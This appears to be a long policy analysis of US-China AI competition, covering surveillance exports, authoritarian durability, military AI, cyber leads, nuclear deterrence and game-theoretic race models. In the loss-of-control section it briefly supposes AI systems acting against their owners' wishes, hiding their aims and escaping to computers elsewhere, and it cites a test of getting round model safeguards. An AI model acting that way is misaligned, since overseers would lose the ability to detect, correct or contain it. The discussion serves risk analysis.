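China exports more AI surveillance technology than any other country, according to Ryan and colleagues. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2019) found Chinese companies supplying it to 63 countries and American companies to 32. Some newer products control the internet. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reports that Geedge Networks sells a commercial version of China's Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and is developing profiles of people's "political risk". In 2025, leaked documents showed that Geedge's customers included Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Myanmar and Pakistan.

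Anthropic states as fact that such exports have helped autocrats stifle dissent. *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, warns that China aims for a "techno-authoritarian global order". Neither compares buyers before and after their purchases. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because a government planning a crackdown has more reason to buy surveillance equipment and would have become more repressive anyway.

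*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a follow-up to *AI-tocracy*, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. The quality of the importers' institutions tended to decline around the same time. The technology may have made these countries more authoritarian, or their governments may have bought it because they were already moving in that direction.

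An American lead in frontier models would probably do little to stop these sales. Buyers want cameras, filters and software that are cheap and good enough, and China can already supply them. CNAS recommends that Washington counter the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer alternatives compatible with democracy. Doing so depends more on price and finance than on having the best model.

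### Rulers who get bad information

Sceptics reply that AI may leave an authoritarian government worse informed. Rulers who punish people for bad news stop hearing it. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise China from 1958, local officials greatly exaggerated harvests in their reports. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved.

The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace applied this to AI in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in Foreign Affairs. If people hide their opinions and officials falsify their reports, a system trained on the resulting data will reproduce the falsehoods. A ruler may trust its output more than an official's because it looks objective. Policies based on the output then create more distorted data.

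Chinese rules make this distortion more likely. A 2025 national standard tells AI developers to exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal or undesirable". Ryan and colleagues showed Baidu's Ernie model a photograph of a 2009 protest in London by Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. The model's English answer mentioned the Chinese government's persecution of the group, while its Chinese answer described the group as a serious danger to the public. A Chinese official who relied on such a model in Chinese would be worse informed than a foreigner who used it in English.

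Predicting dissent is also difficult because organisers are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is organising protests in a city of ten million, and the software classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. It would flag 990 of the 1,000 organisers and almost 100,000 other people, so only about one flagged person in a hundred would be an organiser. If an officer spent two hours checking each case, the checks would take about 200,000 hours, or a year's work for 100 officers.

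There are good replies to each of these points. A language model could do the first round of checks in the example for a small fraction of the cost. A ruler who does not mind detaining innocent people can also skip the checks, much as the authorities in Xinjiang did. Security agencies can use models without the public versions' censorship, and Liu and colleagues found that even some models that refuse to help write political criticism are very good at recognising it. Much of the useful data is not speech, such as satellite images of crops and records of electricity use. Local officials would find these harder to falsify than a written report, so AI might help Beijing check up on them.

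Somebody still has to set up the system and present its results, and the ruler can punish that person for an unwelcome answer. People who know that AI monitors them may also hide their views more carefully.

A badly informed regime can survive for a long time. Mao stayed in power until he died in 1976, more than a decade after the Great Leap Forward famine. Bad information is therefore a strong reason to expect an authoritarian government to make worse economic and military decisions, but a much weaker reason to expect it to lose control.

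### Could AI weaken the Party?

AI might also threaten the Party directly. People can strip the censorship from open-weight models and ask them whatever they like. A surveillance system that covers everyone also covers the leadership, and it gives great power to whoever runs it. The Party has long worried about officials with that kind of power. Zhou Yongkang ran China's security services until 2012, and in 2015, under Xi, a court sentenced him to life in prison.

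Outsiders could also get into surveillance systems. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that a researcher using the name NetAskari had easily opened a demonstration version of a tracking system built for the police in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing, and that the demonstration contained real data. The Party would also have to worry about AI that did not reliably follow its instructions.

The Party has already overcome a similar threat from the internet. In 2000 President Clinton compared controlling the internet in China to nailing Jell-O to the wall, but the Party then built the world's most elaborate system of online censorship. Its rules for AI models extend that system, and HRIC found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 avoided questions about Xi Jinping and the events of 4 June 1989. Given this record, the public's use of AI is a smaller danger to the Party than a rival inside the leadership who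 gains control of the surveillance system.

### A regime that nobody can overthrow

The most extreme fear is that an authoritarian government could use AI to stay in power for centuries. The economist Bryan Caplan discussed a stable totalitarian world government as a catastrophic risk in 2008, well before modern AI, and later writers have treated AI as the technology most likely to make one possible.

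Suppressing protest would not be enough. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed only 32. So several things would have to be true:

- Machines would have to do the physical work of enforcement as well as the surveillance.
- The AI would have to obey the ruler reliably and resist tampering by insiders and foreigners.
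- The regime would need a way to prevent splits among its leaders and to settle who rules when one of them dies.
- The economy would have to keep running even if people did not cooperate willingly.
- No foreign state could be able to defeat the regime or outperform it so clearly that its own elite lost faith.

None of these conditions holds today. China's drones and robots do not police cities on their own, and AI developers cannot yet guarantee that their most capable systems will follow instructions. Succession might be the hardest condition to meet, because AI could help a ruler find disloyal colleagues but would not by itself determine who inherits control of the AI.

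Rulers could gain a great deal without meeting all the conditions. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting 34 years. Cutting the annual risk by a quarter, to 1.5 per cent, extends that to 46 years, and cutting it to 0.2 per cent extends it to almost 350. The evidence on facial recognition could support a modest reduction at most, because it concerns protests and few rulers fall to protests. An analyst who calls a regime's rule "permanent" assumes an annual risk close to zero, which has no precedent.

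Some analysts still give this scenario more weight than an ordinary military defeat because countries can recover from defeat. West Germany and Japan were prosperous democracies within a few decades of 1945, and Poland and Czechoslovakia regained their freedom in 1989 after four decades of Soviet domination. Suppose an analyst sees a 10 per cent chance of a defeat whose effects last 50 years and a 1 per cent chance of a tyranny that lasts 1,000. The expected harm is 5 years from the defeat and 10 from the tyranny. But nobody can tell whether the chance of the tyranny is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent its expected harm falls to one year.

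The scenario is also a weaker argument for an American lead than it first seems. If China is months behind, a lead delays the tools of repression by only months, and Chinese citizens will still live with them. A lead could prevent permanent rule only by keeping some tools out of Beijing's reach for much longer, or by protecting other countries from Chinese domination. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that being authoritarian "is an internal characteristic of countries" and does not make China a threat to others. On this view, analysts should ask whether a country is aggressive.

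That is a fair correction to arguments that assume a repressive government will seek conquest. But China already represses critics abroad, and a government that no longer needed public consent could also take greater risks in foreign policy. Whether China would do so depends on Beijing's aims, which analysts cannot infer from its methods of domestic control.

### The same tools in a democracy

Democratic governments depend on human enforcers too. American officials have resigned rather than carry out orders, and in 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A president or small group that controlled obedient AI would need fewer people who might resign or leak. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and two colleagues at the research group Forethought, describes this danger, which applies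 first to the country with the best AI.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepts part of the objection. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote in a January 2026 essay that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", but he also argued that democracies need limits on their own use of AI, including on mass surveillance of their citizens. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that Anthropic supplies its Claude model to classified government networks through partners such as Palantir, which US immigration authorities use to track down migrants. The article concludes that Anthropic's products could help strengthen autocracy at home.

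British police also use live facial recognition, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) draws on material about both Britain and Xinjiang. Ryan and colleagues argue that harm from such systems in democracies mostly comes from neglect, whereas in China it is deliberate. The distinction is real, but a new government can inherit a surveillance system and change its purpose. Courts, elections and a free press give citizens of a democracy more ways to prevent such a change, provided they act while those institutions still work.

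An American policy aimed only at staying ahead of China would not reduce this danger, and could increase it if the government concentrated the country's best AI in a single secret programme. Analysts can ask of both governments how many people would have to agree before the state could use AI against its own citizens, and what would happen to those who refused. Anthropic's court case against the Pentagon is a partial answer for the United States, since the company had refused to allow uses that included mass domestic surveillance.

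## Tracing how AI becomes economic, military and diplomatic power

A government needs more than a good model to gain power over other states. CNAS warns that building AGI would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant, and that turning AGI into power could sometimes prove unworkable. For example, a model that designs a better missile adds nothing to a country's strength until a factory has built the missile and a crew has learned to use it.

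CNAS lists five mechanisms: growth, influence over information, military capability, loss of control and political effects. Each depends on different steps after the model exists.

### Growth and the spread of general technologies

AI raises economic growth only if companies buy it, reorganise their work around it and use the time they save to produce more. This can happen slowly, as it did with electricity. Many factories first swapped their steam engine for one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains in America came in the 1920s, decades after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

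Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has built a theory of great powers on such cases. He argues that a country's rise depends most on how widely it spreads general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use. The usual view is that it depends on inventing the most important new products and dominating the industries that make them. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain, which Ding attributes to the large number of American engineers who could fit machine tools into ordinary factories. Japan led in several branches of electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which spread computing more widely. For AI, Ding expects a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades, as he told the South China Morning Post in *China vs. USA* (2026).

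Many people take this theory as good news for China, which promotes adoption through the AI+ initiative. Ding does not. In an interview with ChinaTalk he argued that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them. The surveys collected in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* are contradictory:

| Source | Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
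| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents who regularly use AI for work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Robot count, 2024 | Factory robots in operation | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |

The SAS survey is the main evidence for a Chinese lead, and it is the oldest. It also found American organisations slightly ahead in fully implementing AI, by 24 per cent to 19. In the McKinsey survey, work use was almost equal, at 56 per cent in Greater China and 57 per cent in North America, counting people who also used AI privately. CSIS reads the survey as showing more regular use for work in China, by 25 per cent to 15, but those figures exclude the 31 per cent in Greater China and 42 per cent in North America who used AI both for work and privately.

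According to Microsoft, China has about 150 million working-age AI users and the United States has 58 million, but in Ding's theory the share of people using AI matters more than the number. China has five times as many factory robots as the United States, but only about a quarter more per person. The United States is well ahead in cloud computing, which makes it easier for companies to add AI to their existing software. Current figures therefore do not show that China is spreading AI faster than the United States overall, though it probably is in manufacturing. None of the surveys measures whether AI made people more productive.

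The theory has limits. In his Senate testimony, Ding (2023) said it concerns long-run economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. A country could fall behind in long-run growth and still win a war in the meantime. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because a capable enough model could do much of the engineering needed to fit it into a business.

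### Could an economic lead feed on itself?

Models of the two economies can give precise answers that depend almost entirely on what the modellers put in. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, simulate China and the United States and find that China could catch up or partly overtake. They assume that the maturity of each country's AI follows an S-shaped curve,

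s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0))),

where k is the speed of progress and t0 is the year in which the country is halfway. They give China k = 0.38 and t0 = 5, and the United States k = 0.30 and t0 = 3. The two curves cross where 0.38(t − 5) = 0.30(t − 3), or after 12.5 years, so China overtakes by assumption. The lower American speed comes from the SAS survey's 83 and 65 per cent. If both countries had the same k, China would never overtake on this measure.

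RAND's Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, asks a more general question: when does a temporary lead grow by itself instead of fading? In Sytsma's model better technology leads to wider deployment, deployment produces experience that improves the technology, and the extra income pays for more hardware. If hardware is plentiful and rivals can copy, the lead grows when

βρ > λxλz.

Here β measures how strongly wider deployment improves the technology, and ρ measures how strongly better technology widens deployment. λx and λz are the yearly rates at which gaps in technology and deployment would shrink without these effects. If those rates are 15 and 20 per cent, for example, λxλz is 0.03, and the lead grows if β and ρ are both above about 0.17.

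Sytsma ran thousands of simulations of a leading and a following economy, each covering 20 years. In about a fifth, the two economies converged. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of the head start and how fast capital adjusted, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. These extreme cases took about ten years on average to reach that gap, and 96 per cent of them included AI that improves itself. In the remaining runs the lead grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only 30 per cent richer, a smaller gap than today's between the American and Chinese economies.

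These shares are not probabilities, because nobody has measured β or ρ. Sytsma drew both at random from between 0 and 1, and about 86 per cent of those pairs have a product above 0.03. In five eighths of the range for λx, a technology lead also widens by itself. The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. Its more useful result is that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small, especially when the leader's advantage comes from reinvested income rather than self-improving AI.

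### RAND's five races

A country can lead in models and trail in using them. Kahl and Mitre divide the contest into five races and think the American position is much weaker outside the first:

| Race | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing better AI | A narrow lead | Months behind |
| Using AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies | Slow buying, late access to the newest models | The state can direct commercial technology to military use |
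| Using AI across the economy | Strong in software, weak in factories | World leader in installing industrial robots |
| Supplying AI to the world | Concentrates on wealthy partners | Offers cheap, "good enough" systems to poorer countries |
| Cutting corners on safety | Tempted to join in | Tempted to join in |

The last is a race that both countries should want to avoid. Anthropic has a similar list of four fronts (intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience) but ranks intelligence first because it expects the best models to win users at home and abroad. Kahl and Mitre think being first may not be decisive as frontier models become easier to obtain. Anthropic's ranking suits its business, but small differences in ability do matter for some uses, such as finding flaws in software, though they mostly don't for answering customers' questions.

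### What intelligentized warfare means

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describe their modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation means modern ships, aircraft and vehicles, and informatisation means linking them through networks. Intelligentisation means using AI, big data and similar technologies throughout the force. In 2020 China decided to speed up all three at once by 2027, according to Stokes (2024).

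Chinese strategists expect future wars to be contests between whole military systems. The PLA would use AI to find weak points in an enemy's system, such as command posts, sensors and communication links, and strike them before the enemy could react. Some strategists also write about more advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* is a translation of an article that the PLA's newspaper printed in January 2025 in its column on intelligentized warfare. The column had run to more than 70 instalments by April 2023. Such articles show that officers are debating AGI, but they don't show that the PLA has a plan for it.

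Procurement records are better evidence of what the PLA wants now. For *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), CSET researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and studied those on command, intelligence and targeting. The PLA asked for software to help commanders choose targets, software to find American ships and submarines, and tools to make and detect deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

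Most budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests the requests were for prototypes. The researchers found no requests for major weapons, but classified purchases would not appear in public records. A request shows only that a unit wanted something, not that a supplier delivered it or that it worked.

The PLA has since asked for specific commercial models. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarises a congressional report, the PLA issued a notice in October 2024 seeking Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network, and another in January 2026 seeking servers that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. In July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, to support "intelligent attack". The congressional committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had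 used DeepSeek. Recorded Future judges in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA has probably bought generative AI for intelligence work. Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in developing defence systems.

The Department of War's annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), says that China continues to speed up its development of military AI and expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, which is a target for readiness, not a date for an invasion. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) adds that the department saw Beijing catching up in generative AI.

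### What holds the PLA back

Money is probably not China's main obstacle. A Washington consultancy estimates that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. China also has the factories to build drones in very large numbers.

People may be a bigger obstacle. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and its leaders have complained of "peace disease", the complacency of an army that has not fought for decades. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) borrows the term to ask whether the PLA is ready for battle, and devotes a chapter to exploiting its weaknesses. Xi has also removed many senior officers in corruption investigations. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) describes disruption and progress at the same time, so the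 purges have not stopped the build-up.

Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA hopes AI will make up for weaknesses it sees in its officers. This is risky because an inexperienced officer is less likely to notice when the software is wrong. An army that hasn't fought a recent war also has little combat data for training or testing such software. American forces have more combat experience, but none against an opponent as strong as China.

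Another weakness is that China's defence companies have struggled to develop the technology for intelligentisation, so the PLA is turning to commercial suppliers. The policy that Kahl and Mitre regard as a structural advantage is therefore partly a remedy for this problem. Probasco and colleagues say the PLA has also sought advanced American-designed chips.

Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a new AI capability in "weeks, not years", and gives autonomous targeting, swarm coordination and the discovery of software flaws as examples. This is plausible for software that runs on existing computers. But a drone swarm also needs drones, radios that work under jamming and trained crews. Even the PLA's prototypes often have deadlines of several months.

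### Cyber operations and the value of five months

A few months' lead matters most in cyber operations, because attackers can reach targets anywhere and use a new ability as soon as the model works. Defenders can also move quickly, which is why Anthropic gave only selected partners access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in the browser that month than in all of 2025.

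In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models at exploiting software flaws. But in September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. By that account, the American lead in this skill lasted about five months.

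A five-month lead is valuable only if people install the repairs. Suppose the defenders write every repair in the first month and the rival gets an equally good model after five. If half of the remaining users install the repairs each month, about 6 per cent are still exposed when the rival catches up. If it takes six months for half of them to install the repairs, about 63 per cent are still exposed. Hospitals and water companies tend to be slow because they run old equipment that they can't easily switch off.

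Anthropic points out that if a Chinese laboratory had been first, Beijing could have used the same months to break into networks. Chinese hackers had already begun doing so without such a model. The Pentagon says that in 2024 the Chinese campaign known as Volt Typhoon got into American critical infrastructure and showed that it could disrupt the armed forces in a conflict. Weaker models are also dangerous. The House committee describes break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions this autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Better American models do not protect an organisation that has not repaired its systems.

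A cyber lead could matter a great deal in the opening days of a war, when delaying ships or aircraft might decide whether Taiwan held out. But engineers would eventually restore most systems, and each side would keep finding the other's hackers, so the advantage would probably not last for years.

### Would AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

Claims of military dominance are hardest to justify when the rival has nuclear weapons. Each side expects that the other could still destroy its cities after absorbing a first strike, so neither can safely attack. Goldstein and Salib ask whether AGI will break this mutual deterrence.

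AI could threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. It might track submarines and mobile missile launchers by combining data from many sensors, and the PLA has shown interest in this by requesting software to detect undersea vessels. AI might also disable an enemy's command system through a cyberattack or greatly improve missile defences. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* calls such ideas "wonder-weapons" and argues that they would bring significant advantages, but that there would still be limits on turning military strength into political results.

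The political scientist James Fearon makes the fullest case against the idea that AI could enable a disarming nuclear strike, in the RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that an attacker would have to destroy virtually the whole arsenal on the first attempt, using a plan it could not have tested. Meanwhile, the defender could add decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver warheads.

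The arithmetic supports Fearon's argument. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all and should expect three to survive. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.97 per cent chance of destroying each one.

The calculation would change if the chances were not independent. A cyberattack on the command system might stop every launcher at once, or it might stop none. This is the best argument that AI could remove deterrence, because the attacker would need only one success. But the attacker would have to risk its own cities on an attack it could never rehearse against the real system, and the defender could prepare orders for crews who lost contact. AI is therefore unlikely to remove deterrence between well-prepared nuclear powers, even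 if one becomes far stronger in other ways.

Leaders may still believe that it could. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about a technology, whether or not they are right, and a government that feared losing its deterrent might consider a preventive attack.

### Loss of control and politics at home

Loss of control is how a better model could weaken its owner. A government or company would first have to give an AI system authority over something important, such as a network or a weapon, and then fail to notice in time that the system was acting against its owner's wishes. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop (FAS 2026) broadly agreed that such risks grow as systems reason better and act more independently, rather than depending on a single milestone called AGI. A system's hidden aims may also be hard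 to detect.

The country that adopts AI fastest could be the first harmed by it. This risk is a reason for caution about Ding's advice to spread technologies widely, and about any American plan to rush new models into the armed forces. The harm could also reach other countries, since a system that escaped its owners' control might use computers anywhere.

Evidence on which country runs the greater risk is thin. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests that used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But that test measured whether people could misuse the models, not whether the models would disobey them.

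The political effects are even harder to predict. AI could raise output and still weaken a government if many people lost their jobs and blamed their leaders. Kahl and Mitre worry that mass unemployment could destabilise the United States. But young people in China already struggle to find work, and an American government can lose an election without the political system collapsing. For these reasons, CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society. An analyst should not assume that the country with the better models will also handle the disruption better.

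### Selling AI to the rest of the world

A country can gain influence abroad by supplying AI that others come to rely on. The Chinese State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House committee. Researchers at a Chinese state academy described a strategy of cheap exports followed by "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning customers would find it hard to leave.

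Chinese models have found customers, including in America. The committee's investigation covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. These companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer service, programming and taking inventory, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. CNAS researcher Vivek Chilukuri, quoted in the centre's *Sharper* (2026), says these models are growing in popularity around the world as free alternatives that users can customise.

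Popularity does not always bring money or control. In May Anthropic wrote that businesses used Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier models, and that investors had begun to worry about how the developers would earn money from them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon alone have more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure. Influence also depends on what exactly the customer has bought:

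| Product | What the supplier could do later | How hard it is to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded open-weight model | Stop publishing new versions or change the licence for them | Often easy, and the customer keeps the old version |
| Model on the supplier's servers | Raise prices or cut off access | Moderate |
| Data centre with chips and maintenance | Withhold spare parts, new chips and software updates | Hard, and may take years |

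The House committee compares Chinese models to the telephone equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to American carriers. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The committee is right that models are harder to trace, since companies can rename and adapt them. But by its own account, replacing a model can take months, while removing the equipment takes years. The comparison will be stronger if Chinese developers keep their best models on their own servers. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

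Data centres offer more lasting influence, and China has helped build them in Asia, Africa and Latin America through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad. A shortage of chips seriously limits this effort, because every advanced chip China exports is one fewer for its own laboratories. The United States has more to sell, but Kahl and Mitre say American companies concentrate on rich countries and leave many poorer ones underserved.

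Supplying models could also give a country influence over information, the remaining mechanism on CNAS's list. This would depend on people asking the model about politics and believing its answers. A customer-service program gives them few opportunities to ask, and a company that downloads a model can retrain it to remove a political slant, if it notices one. A chatbot that millions of people used for news would be much more influential. The PLA's interest in deepfakes suggests a more direct approach, which works through social media and doesn't require anyone to adopt a Chinese model.

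### How to judge a claim of decisive advantage

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. To judge such a claim, an analyst can begin by estimating how long the leader would have a working capability before the rival had one too:

useful lead = lag between models + rival's fielding time − leader's fielding time.

Fielding time is the time between having a model and having the capability in service. Suppose one country's models are five months ahead. If both countries need a month to start finding software flaws with AI, the leader can do so five months before its rival. If the leader needs 24 months to put AI-controlled drones into service and the rival needs only 18, the rival gets them a month earlier. These times are illustrative, but when the lead in models is only months, a modest difference in how fast the two armed forces adopt new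 equipment can matter more than that lead.

The rival may be able to counter the capability without copying it. It could respond to better missile defences with more missiles or decoys, and to drones with jamming. If it can do this before the leader finishes building the capability, the useful lead disappears even if the rival's models stay behind. Large projects give the most warning, because satellites can photograph factories and missile sites under construction.

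In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) model how shortages of chips, electricity, water and skilled staff slow the growth of a country's AI. These shortages take different lengths of time to fix, so a country can have plenty of chips but no electricity to run them. Data centres are also large, fixed targets, and Clancy and Naugle note that Iran has attacked some with drones. They assume that a country's AI power follows from its total compute, so their model leaves out fielding.

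Self-improving AI might greatly shorten these delays by designing better factories, weapons and robots. People who expect a decisive advantage often argue that it would remove them, but somebody or something would still have to mine materials, build machines and test the results. Most of Sytsma's extreme cases needed about ten years, even though AI could do all human work in the model. An analyst should ask anyone who predicts dominance within months which of these steps would take only days, and why a rival with nuclear weapons would have to give in.

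## Modelling how each side reacts to the other

Analysts can't predict what each government will do from its capabilities alone, because its best choice depends on what it expects the other to choose. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. An analyst writes down the players, their options and how much each player values every outcome, then looks for an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player would want to change alone. Analysts can't use this method to learn what Washington and Beijing value, but they can use it to work out which beliefs lead to a race and which to restraint, and so find the source of their own disagreements.

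### From a race to a game of trust

Suppose each government can either race towards the most powerful AI or hold back. In each cell below, the first number is the value of the outcome to the United States and the second is its value to China.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back on advanced AI, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, even though each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

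Now suppose a government racing alone would run a serious risk of losing control of its AI, which lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, because neither side would give up 3 to get 2. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because neither would give up 1 to get 0. Which one results depends on trust. If a government thinks the chance that the other side will hold back is q, holding back is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. It should therefore hold back only if q is above one half.

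Changing the payoff for racing alone turned the race into a game of trust, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. An analyst who expects AI to be controllable and decisive will set that payoff at 4, while one who fears losing control will set it at 2. If the second analyst also thinks a mutual race would probably end in disaster, and values it at −1, holding back is best whatever the other side does.

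The Cairo Review notes that many American policymakers describe the contest as zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so there is nothing to negotiate. In both tables, each side prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, so neither game is zero-sum. Calling the contest zero-sum means assuming that no outcome could be worse for both countries than another, which is hard to believe of a technology that might escape its owners' control.

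### Root's sequence of games

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and adds one complication at a time. The last column gives the assumption each result depends on.

| Step | Result | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | Both sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth | Sabotage pays whatever the other side does, and nobody can punish it later |
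| "Wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough | Stronger incentives to compete | The weapons work before the rival can copy or counter them |
| Repeated play | More competition and instability | Future punishment does not deter enough |
| Pre-emptive strikes | More instability still | Striking first is better than waiting |
| Shared risks that build up over time | Cooperation against the spread of AGI becomes possible | Both sides suffer the harm, and both know it |

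Repetition usually helps cooperation, so the result for repeated play is surprising. In the first table above, a government that cheats gains 1 in the current round (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round if the other side responds by racing permanently. Cooperation holds as long as each government values the next round at least a third as much as the current one.

A decisive weapon changes this calculation, because a government that has one need not fear punishment. Suppose each side values the next round at 90 per cent of this one, and cheating has some chance of producing a permanent win worth 4 in every round. Cooperation then breaks down once that chance passes about 63 per cent. Much of Root's pessimistic result probably comes from adding the weapons to the model before the repeated rounds. An analyst who doubts that AI could produce such a weapon soon should expect repeated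 dealings between the two governments to help sustain cooperation.

Root gives misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and proliferation as examples of shared risks. These risks can make cooperation worthwhile even after all the competitive pressures are taken into account. The conclusion therefore depends on how large the shared risks are compared with the prize, which game theory cannot determine.

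### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known model of safety in a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits it with first formalising the race to the bottom. In the model, each team i has a capability ci, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety si between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ci − si finishes first, so more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability si and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

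A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e. Enmity, e, runs from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its safety below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. It will do that unless letting the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e), is at least as good. The leader therefore chooses the highest level of safety at which the second team has no reason to overtake, which is

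s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity cuts the chance to 60 per cent. The model therefore supports both the American case for a large lead and the case for better relations with Beijing.

Its most surprising finding is that knowledge of rivals makes the race more dangerous. If two teams know nothing about either side's capability, even their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(2e). With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the chance rises to 67 per cent on average, because close contests are common and safety collapses in them. (The effect of partial knowledge is less regular. When enmity is low, two teams that each know only their own capability can take more risk than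 two that know everything.)

American and Chinese laboratories are close to the model's dangerous case, in which teams know each other's capabilities, since public tests show within weeks how far apart their released AI systems are. But this finding about capabilities gives no reason to reject inspectors who check that a laboratory is being careful, because teams in the model cannot inspect each other's safety measures or make agreements about them.

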